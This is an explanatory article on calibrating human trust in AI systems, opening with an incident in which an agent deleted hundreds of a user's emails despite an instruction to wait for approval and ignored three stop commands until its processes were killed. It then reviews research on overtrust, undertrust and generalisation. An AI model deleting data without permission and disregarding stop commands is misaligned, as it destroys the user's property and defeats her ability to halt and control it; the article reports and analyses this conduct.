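# Trusting AI systems before checking that they handle real operating conditions

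## What it means to trust a system under given operating conditions

People and organisations often begin to rely on an AI system before anyone has checked that it works in the setting where they will use it. A system that did well in a demonstration or a small pilot may then face larger files, different users, older equipment or wider permissions. These and any other features of the setting that can affect performance are the system's operating conditions. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked at how to match an operator's trust to what the machine can do (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, *How Much Trust is Enough?*, 2026). Much of that work concerned autopilots and factory controllers, but the same questions now arise for software agents that read a person's mail and act on it.

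### An agent and two inboxes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), described how an AI agent had deleted her email against her instructions. For weeks she had used the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw running on a Mac mini, on what she called a toy inbox, where it worked well. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked it what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it continued until she reached the Mac mini and killed the processes there. According to the agent's later description, it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

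Yue blames the size of the real inbox. A language model works from a limited amount of text, called its context window, and everything the agent handles goes into it, including the contents of the emails. When the window fills up, the software replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares this to the lossy compression of a photograph. Yue thinks the summary dropped her instruction to wait, though it evidently kept the task of clearing out old mail.

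That is Yue's own diagnosis, and it is uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, might have missed one, and had not worked this part out. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why new messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, though her wording may have mattered, since readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later exchange in which she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, and it replied that it did and had broken it. That reply fits badly with a lost instruction, but it is weak evidence, because her question had just restated the rule and a model's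 account of its own past behaviour is a poor guide to the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue and relies on a single press report.

If she is right, the weeks on the toy inbox showed that the agent would make suggestions and wait for approval in a small mailbox. They gave no evidence about what it would do once the history no longer fit in the context window, because that presumably never happened in a small mailbox. If she is wrong about the cause, the lesson is similar, because an agent that ignores such a rule once in a few hundred runs, for reasons unrelated to size, could also behave well for weeks. In either case, the toy inbox could not show whether a stop command sent from a phone would work, since nobody has a reason to stop an agent that is behaving well.

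### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust, from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Yue's trust was her expectation that the agent would wait for her. She relied on it by connecting it to mail she cared about.

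Lee and See distinguish trusting a system from using it, drawing on an older framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort isn't worth it. Someone with too many cases to read may follow recommendations they doubt. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict use from a questionnaire about trust, or infer trust from a log of what people did.

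A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs a stated task under stated conditions. A person's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. A person overtrusts the system when they trust it more than its performance warrants, and undertrusts it when they trust it less.

Both errors do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual names for the resulting behaviour. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse is the automation of a function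 by designers and managers without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, interprets the research as showing that operators often misuse and disuse automation.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, and in particular to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how common faults are where it is used. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 5% of normal checks. If one check in ten meets a real fault, a thousand checks produce 99 true alarms and 45 false ones, so an operator who hears the alarm should usually believe it. In a plant where one check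 in a thousand meets a fault, the same device produces about one true alarm and fifty false ones per thousand checks. An operator there who starts ignoring it is reacting to a real excess of false alarms, but will also ignore the true one.

A person can therefore have the right level of trust on average and still misjudge individual cases. Lee and See use two further terms for this, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the system can do produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment, including whether trust shifts when the context changes and the system's capability changes with it. By her own diagnosis, Yue's mistake was one of specificity. Her trust may have been about right for the toy inbox, but it did not adjust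 when the size of the mailbox changed.

Their account also suggests why trust did not change. They sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Weeks on the toy inbox supplied information about performance, but the important fact was about process. A long session triggers compaction, which may remove an instruction typed into the chat.

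The right amount of trust depends on how well a system performs, so it isn't always moderate. Complete trust is well calibrated for a good pocket calculator, while even moderate trust is too high for a broken one. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed people about facial recognition for police work (711 respondents) and biometric payment (227). They argue that a disposition to trust should generally be moderate to high, and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. But their respondents had watched a short video and were judging hypothetical systems, so their answers could not be compared with actual performance. People who are more inclined to trust automation are also not always worse at noticing its failures. In an experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant,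 against 18.7% for the rest, a result Lee and See call unexpected.

### Trust in a contract

If trust has to be tied to particular functions and conditions, it helps to say exactly what a person trusts a system to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) does this by defining trust in terms of a contract. Under this definition, a person trusts an AI model with respect to a contract when the person believes the model can fulfill it and accepts vulnerability to what the model does. The contract may be explicit or assumed, and may concern accuracy, privacy, equal treatment of two groups, or waiting for permission.

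Under this definition, trust requires risk. By that standard, Yue was hardly trusting the agent during its weeks on the toy inbox, where she presumably had little to lose, and her first real act of trust was the one that went wrong.

Even for accuracy, an overall score is a poor statement of the contract, because a user needs to know what separates the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation of the model reveals that it tends to be right about one kind of case and wrong about another, a user can now trust it for the first kind, even though its score is the same as before.

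Whether a system can be trusted with a task often depends on its operating conditions. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that does well on samples resembling its training data but badly on samples with features that were infrequent there, although the contract (what the system is trusted to do) appears to be the same. They conclude that the contract should include the context. For example, "The agent waits for approval before deleting anything" is incomplete unless it specifies the size of the mailbox, the length of the session, and where the instruction is stored. The written set of conditions under which a system is designed to work is its operational design domain. A difference between the data it was built or tested on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. People sometimes already trust tools in this conditional way. Jacovi and colleagues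 quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents and confidently expects it to crash on long ones.

A belief that a system will keep its contract can be correct by luck, so Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, an evaluator measures how much a person trusts the system, makes the system better or worse at keeping the contract, and measures the trust again. The trust was warranted to the extent that it changes with the system. If a polished interface won the user over, making the system's predictions worse will leave the trust where it was. That trust is unwarranted even when the system happens to be good, and it won't drop if the system stops being good.

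Yue's trust was warranted for the contract "waits for approval in a small mailbox", because she would surely have noticed if the agent had deleted mail from the toy inbox without asking, and would have trusted it less. Her trust was unwarranted for the contract she needed. If the agent had been worse only at keeping an instruction through compaction, she would have seen no difference in the toy inbox and trusted it just as much. This holds whether or not compaction caused what happened that day.

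Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust presupposes a well-defined task and a stable standard of correctness. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks a tool for the shorter path, follows its correct answer, and is hurt when a storm catches her without shelter. The advice was trustworthy, but following it was a bad choice because distance was only part of what she had to decide. The same worry applies to email, where which messages deserve deleting depends on preferences that Yue may have formed only as she looked at the suggestions. But whether the agent waited for permission is a matter of fact. Benk and Sokol grant that calibration suits well-specified problems, so their argument is best read as a limit on its scope. It is a reason to write contracts narrow enough to check, and to admit that keeping them doesn't show that the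 decision was wise.

### Adaptability

A buyer learns little from hearing that a system is "adaptable", because the word covers three different abilities. The system may keep working unchanged when conditions change, adjust itself to the new conditions, or detect that conditions have gone beyond what it can handle and stop or ask for help.

An agent with the first ability would obey the approval rule in a mailbox of any size. An agent that adjusted might work through the mail in small batches, or copy the rule into a permanent file before its context window filled. An agent that recognised its limits would stop when it could no longer confirm what it was allowed to do. It could be useless on large mailboxes and still be safe to use.

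These abilities can conflict. Compaction is an adjustment that lets an agent keep working when a session is too long for its context window. If Yue's diagnosis is right, compaction let the agent continue the task but also made it lose the restriction on that task. An agent that crashed when its window filled would have been less adaptable but would have done less damage.

They also call for different evidence. To show that a system works unchanged, testers have to run it across the range of conditions. If a system adjusts, they have to test it after the adjustment, because earlier results describe it as it was before. To find out whether a system recognises its limits, they have to push it past them on purpose and count how often it stops. After the deletions, the OpenClaw agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file and promised that they would not recur. Tom's Hardware reports that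 text in that file effectively survives compaction, so the rule is more likely to be there when it applies, but this doesn't show that the agent will follow it.

### Validation and verification

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its written specification, from validation, which gathers evidence that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose a specification requires the software to summarise the history and resume the task when the context window is full. According to Yue's diagnosis, the agent did exactly that. A verifier would find no fault, even though the user lost her mail, because the specification did not require a user's restrictions to still apply after the summary.

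Validation is useful only to the extent that the test matches how the system will be used. Jacovi and colleagues observe that people who trust a model because of its test results are in effect trusting the evaluation, and they list what it assumes. The data must accurately represent its source, with correct labels and a distribution that suits the contract, meaning the behavior the system is trusted to deliver. The source must not have changed much since the data was collected. The measure must also represent the contract, so that a system can score well only if it behaves as the contract requires.

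The toy inbox fails on the first count because a small mailbox doesn't represent a large one, and it may also fail on the last. If "working well" meant that the suggestions looked sensible, Yue was measuring the quality of the advice, but the contract that mattered was about permission. Using a dummy mailbox as large as the real one and counting every message deleted before approval would have come much closer to testing that contract, without putting real messages at risk.

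## Why people trust a system before they have evidence

Yue had watched her agent work for weeks, though on the wrong mailbox. Many people start relying on a system without having seen it do anything. Their expectations come from other machines, from other people, and from the way the product looks and talks. Some trust of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody has time to test every tool before first using it, and anyone who insisted on doing so would miss out on many tools that work. But most of these expectations would be the same whether the system were good or bad at the job, so the trust is largely unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

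### Where initial trust comes from

*Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of 127 studies, divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as the workload, the risks, and the person's mood and confidence in their own ability. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. The review splits learned trust into a part that exists before the first use, based on reputation or experience with similar products, and a part that develops as the person watches the system work. Only the second part depends on how this particular system performs, and a new user has not yet developed it.

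Many people start out expecting a machine to be almost perfect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust even when the aid didn't deserve it.

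In earlier experiments by the same group, published in 2002, students said they preferred an automated aid to a human one, yet they were more likely to neglect the automated aid's help. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this to a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will not make mistakes. A machine's mistake contradicts that expectation, while a human helper's mistake changes little because people already expect humans to make them. If this explanation is right, the same expectation leads people to trust a machine too much before they see its first error and too little afterward.

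Experience with ordinary software encourages people to trust a system before they have evidence. A spreadsheet that adds up one column correctly will add up the next one too, and when a conventional program fails, it often crashes or displays an error message. Someone with long experience of such programs has good reason to expect many successes after seeing one, and to assume that all is well if no error appears. Neither assumption is safe with a language model, which can solve a problem and then fail on a slightly reworded version in the same confident tone.

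Hoff and Bashir report that people also trust a system more when someone describes it as reputable or expert, although this trust may fall faster once the system makes noticeable errors. A well-known brand is some evidence of quality, since a company with a reputation to protect has a reason to test what it sells. But the company chooses the test conditions, which may differ from the buyer's.

In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of short descriptions of fictional AI products, and asked which product in each pair they would trust more and why. The descriptions gave no specifics about the quality of the data or the algorithm. Respondents most often said that the product was relevant to them or seemed useful, though usefulness is a reason to hope that a system works, not a reason to trust it. Many others assumed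 that the product they chose would be more accurate, and many mentioned good experiences with similar products. Because the survey made people choose, some were picking the option they disliked less, so the results are better evidence of how people reason about trust than of how much they trust.

Some of Inie's respondents also assumed safeguards that the description didn't mention. Many of those who preferred an autonomous bus to an autonomous truck thought the bus would still have a driver. This may reflect a more general assumption that somebody else has already made sure a product is safe. That is usually true of lifts, medicines and car brakes, because the law requires tests and inspectors enforce it, but a buyer can infer much less from an AI product being on sale. The assumption is a plausible but unproven source of initial trust, because there is little direct evidence on how often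 people make it.

Fluent language is another source of trust in conversational systems. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, a language model that argued for an assigned answer, which might be false. The first experiment had 123 students, and in each student's first conversation the advisor had no track record yet. When it disagreed with the student in that conversation, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 61% of the time if it was arguing for the wrong one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students had answered these questions with high confidence, and the instructions had warned them that the advisor might be wrong.

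This can't all be attributed to trust in AI. The instructions described the model only as "an advisor", and its hidden prompt directed it to be as persuasive as possible, unlike a normal assistant. Two later experiments help separate the causes. In one, a bare statement that the assistant considered an answer correct was much less persuasive than a conversation, so the label alone can't explain the effect. In the other, participants went along with the model 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that participants tended to rely heavily on the model in the early conversations and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

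### An evacuation robot

The best-known demonstration of trust without evidence is an experiment with a fake fire, which Robinette and colleagues described in 2016 in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room, where the volunteer read an article and filled in a survey. The robot went straight there for half of the 26 people in the main experiment, but for the rest it first entered the wrong room and drove around in circles. A hidden researcher steered it in both cases.

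While each volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards a back exit they had not used before. An exit sign marked the way they had come in. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

In small follow-up studies, Robinette and colleagues made the robot's failures more obvious. An experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, and most of them still followed it when the alarm went off. With six others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most of the six still did not leave the way they had come in, though some of these stayed by the robot and did not enter the room.

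There are several reasons to doubt Robinette and colleagues' reading of this as overtrust. There was smoke in the corridor back to the main entrance, so going the other way was sensible, and in the main experiment the back exit was real. The volunteers may also have suspected that the fire was part of the study and followed the robot to be cooperative. The main experiment compared two versions of the robot's earlier behavior, so it can't show whether people would have followed a printed arrow just as readily. And a robot getting lost on the way to a meeting room is fairly weak evidence that it can't locate the fire exits.

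However, the last objection partly supports the original reading. If the robot's wandering was poor evidence of how it would perform in an emergency, so was everything else the volunteers knew about it. They had only the words on its side and its presence in a university building, apparently as safety equipment. The experiment is good evidence that people under pressure will act on cues like these, and that seeing the robot fail once at a different task may not stop them. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people took part in that test.

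### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint reporting three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a task where right and wrong are easier to tell apart. They gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

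Participants with access to AI could ask a chatbot (GPT-4o) about each puzzle as much as they liked, or not at all, before typing in their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

In Study 1, 238 participants had a chatbot and 121 did not. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% if it was faulty. Participants without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

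Those accuracy figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so they understate the effect on people who did. If accuracy without a consultation was the same as in the group with no chatbot, a rough calculation puts accuracy after a consultation at about 92% when the chatbot was right and 19% when it was wrong. These are close to the rates at which people followed correct advice (92.7%) and overrode faulty advice (20.2%). Once people had consulted the chatbot, their accuracy roughly matched its own, except that they rejected about one in five of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

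Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

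The other two studies tested whether different conditions could weaken the pattern. In Study 2, with 485 participants, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. In Study 3, with 450 participants, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, while the rest received no such rewards or feedback. Participants in both studies could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random and served as a baseline. The table shows all participants' accuracy on the baseline puzzle, and accuracy on the other puzzles for those who used the chatbot at least twice.

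| Condition | Puzzle without AI | AI correct | AI faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every condition, but it did not make people open the chat more often. They opened it on 49.9% of puzzles with a time limit and 53.9% without one. There was also no reliable evidence that time pressure made them worse at telling good advice from bad. People who had a time limit and a correct chatbot still did far better than people who had neither.

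Rewards and feedback helped more, raising the share of faulty answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discriminating, not just more suspicious. However, the gap between correct and faulty advice shrank only from about 50 points to 44. Study 3 changed the reward and the feedback together, so their effects can't be separated. The feedback also gave participants evidence about the chatbot, so they were no longer trusting it blindly by the later puzzles.

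People followed a faulty answer in 79.8% of cases, but this figure exaggerates overtrust because many of them would have given the same answer anyway. More than half of the answers were wrong even without a chatbot. The drop in accuracy is a fairer measure of harm, and by the rough calculation above it was around 27 points among people who consulted the chatbot. Consultation was optional, so the rates of following describe people who chose to ask for help, presumably often because they were unsure. People who seldom or never used the chatbot did about as well as those who had none.

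Shaw and Nave's experiment is a fairly good model of how reliance goes wrong in practice. The participants' trust suited the conditions in which they normally used chatbots. Someone who knew from experience that chatbots usually get such puzzles right would have been reasonable to follow this one, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational. But the experimenters had secretly made the chatbot wrong half the time, and most participants did not notice from its answers, even on puzzles they could have checked with a little arithmetic.

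The results also show the influence of Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer. In Study 1, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow one. Participants were solving short puzzles designed to mislead, and they could lose at most a small bonus for a wrong answer, so the exact rates can't be assumed to hold in a clinic or an office.

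### Evidence that people trust too little

Some well-known research seems to conflict with the evidence above, which suggests that people trust machines by default. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that name. They let participants choose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

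Participants with no experience of the model were more willing to use it than those who had some, which is close to what Dzindolet and colleagues found with the camouflaged soldier. This result is evidence about what happens to initial trust once people see mistakes, and it gives little reason to think that trust starts low. It is often cited as proof that people dislike algorithms, but the paper's subtitle is narrower: *People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err*.

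Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and named it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Experienced national-security forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

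The two findings are compatible, because a person may prefer a machine's judgement to a stranger's and their own to both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists overestimating one's own abilities among the causes of underreliance, along with past errors by the machine and a general discomfort with automation. So whether a study finds aversion or appreciation depends a good deal on what the machine is compared with and whether participants have already seen it fail.

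In more recent work with language models, people also relied too little on the AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw the response of one of two models and answered again. Help from AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers paired with GPT-4o, the stronger model, reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so the workers lost some accuracy by relying on their own judgement.

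When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker followed the model 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues compared this with a simulated rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%. The best possible rate may not be 92%, and the rule used information that no worker had, namely the model's record over up to 50 attempts at the same question.

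For the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, however, the same rule did worse than the real workers by 1.4 percentage points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read the model's response and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. Workers who seem to undertrust an AI may in some cases be reading its responses carefully.

The right benchmark for reliance is also open to question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying, though they may score well. A rule that follows GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements comes close to such compliance. It would have been right for these questions and this model, but it would give little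 protection if the model got worse.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found both overreliance and underreliance in the same people. In their trivia tournament, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents that they knew only by nicknames. On some questions, the team answered first, then saw suggestions from its two agents and gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. Underreliance was the more common mistake for these experienced players when they answered before seeing the AI's suggestions.

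On other questions, the agents could buzz in and answer on the team's behalf unless the team had muted them. One agent heard the opening words of a question, about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it at once. Most teams were slower to react. Gor and colleagues compared each decision to mute with what a team would have done if it had known all the questions and the agents' behaviour in advance. By that standard, which no real team could have met, 73% of the decisions came too late. Because the agents could answer from the start, they kept answering until they had done enough damage for the team to intervene.

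### What people say and what they do

Surveys seem to show that people distrust AI but use it anyway. The largest, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., University of Melbourne with KPMG, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% said they used AI regularly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it.

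Stated distrust can be sincere and can affect behaviour even when people use the systems they say they distrust. People asked about "AI systems" may think of facial recognition and automated hiring as well as the chatbot that helps them write letters. A developer who distrusts generated code can still use it sensibly by running tests on it. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance predicts such gaps between stated trust and use, since people also use a tool because their employer expects it or because it is quick.

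In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who used AI at work also said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These percentages are of people rather than outputs, so they don't measure how often anyone skipped a check, and some of the unchecked outputs surely didn't need one. They do show that general wariness about AI is a poor predictor of whether a person will check a particular answer.

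### When initial trust is too high or too low

How much initial trust a system deserves depends on both the user and the system. Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors are unrelated to the user's. An expert who is right 90% of the time will be right in about 69% of their disagreements with the AI, and should usually keep their own answer. A novice who is right 60% of the time will be right in only about 27% of disagreements, and should usually accept the AI's answer. The same level of trust could easily be too high for the expert and too low for the novice. If the AI's accuracy falls to 55% where the novice works, the novice will be right in about 55% of disagreements and should usually keep their own answer too.

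In practice, a person's errors and an AI's are related. If both have learned from the same textbooks, they will often agree for the same bad reason. In the model that Kong and colleagues use, a worker who ignores this overlap counts the shared evidence twice. Suppose λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has, and β is the weight she gives the AI's evidence (1 being full trust). A weak enough AI will then make her less accurate than she would be alone whenever λ is greater than 1 − β/2. That threshold is a half with full trust and rises to three-quarters when β is 0.5. Some undertrust can therefore protect a person who can't tell which parts of the advice are new. But the estimated overlap in their data was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so this protection does little to justify the workers' caution.

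Users can't tell from the usual sources of initial trust which of these situations they are in. Initial trust is therefore most likely to be too high when users can't judge the answers and don't soon find out which were wrong. When Jones and colleagues gave participants feedback after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently accurate advisor 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Participants who got no feedback followed the accurate advisor 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Most people who consult a chatbot about a rash or a contract are closer to the group without feedback.

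People are most likely to trust a strong system too little at first when it contradicts an answer they are confident in, or when they have just seen it make a memorable mistake. The harm from trusting too little or too much also differs from task to task. Someone who ignores a good suggestion about an email loses a few minutes and can accept the next one, but someone who lets an untested agent delete the email may not get it back.

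## How success in one setting becomes trust in another

As people use a system, they begin to judge it by its record rather than by their first impressions. The record is better evidence than a brand name or a fluent reply, but it comes from particular cases, and people apply it to others. How much harm this does depends on how fast successes build trust and which new tasks people extend that trust to.

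### How successes and failures change trust

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured trust after every use of an automated aid. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then decided, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, they chose alone, received the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

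A careful statistician who thought the aid was usually right would also react more strongly to its failures than to its successes. Suppose a person thinks the aid is right with probability m, on evidence worth n past cases. Under the standard rule for updating such an estimate, one more success raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 1) and one more failure lowers it by m/(n + 1). If m is 80%, a failure counts four times as much as a success, because it is more surprising. In the experiment a failure counted a little under three times as much, which is what the rule gives when m is about 73%. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, so the match may be a coincidence, but the asymmetry alone doesn't show that people overreact to a machine's failures. After 40 rounds, average trust was still in the right order, at 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

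More worryingly, people may partly forgive errors that do them no harm. When participants had first chosen the correct picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own answer. Part of the difference may arise because those who kept their answer already trusted the aid less and so had less trust to lose. But if people do partly forgive harmless errors, a low-stakes trial will leave them with more trust than the system's record supports.

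The timing and severity of an error also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to review 14 images alongside an AI classifier, playing either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. For most participants, the classifier raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Earlier raters had classed the false alarms as severe or mild. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild one did.

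The classifier was right on 13 of 14 images in each of these groups. It is reasonable to trust a system less when its errors are severe, since the consequences of errors matter as well as their number. Giving extra weight to the latest error is harder to justify unless the system may be getting worse. The effect was also limited, as the significant differences between individual groups all came from the military scenario. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who saw no error, the evidence that severity and timing worked in combination became weak (p = 0.08). They collected the ratings right after the last image, so some of the effect may fade within a day.

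Both experiments measured trust in a task that people had just watched the system do. Neither asked what participants expected on a different one.

### What people infer from the answers they have seen

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen a model answer one question revise their beliefs about whether it would answer another correctly. They call this the human generalization function. People choose which questions to give a general-purpose model, so its performance in use depends on both what it can do and what they think it can do.

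A more capable model can do worse in practice if its successes lead people to trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic. A user who tries the second decides that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If each user sends 100 questions of every kind they consider safe, the first model gets all 100 right, while the second gets 100 of its 300 wrong. The second model also answers twice as many questions correctly, so whether it is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

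To see how people generalise, the researchers surveyed them using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's response to a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Someone who sees a model get a question about a television sitcom right learns nothing about its arithmetic, and respondents seem to have understood this. The researchers therefore favoured pairs that were likely to change people's estimates in later rounds, and collected 18,972 survey responses in all.

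The researchers trained a small language model called BERT on these responses to predict when a belief would change. It predicted that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%), much as trust changed more after failures in the picture experiment. People sometimes drew badly wrong conclusions from right answers. For example, Llama-2 70B, one of the larger open models of 2023, correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions. Respondents who saw that answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

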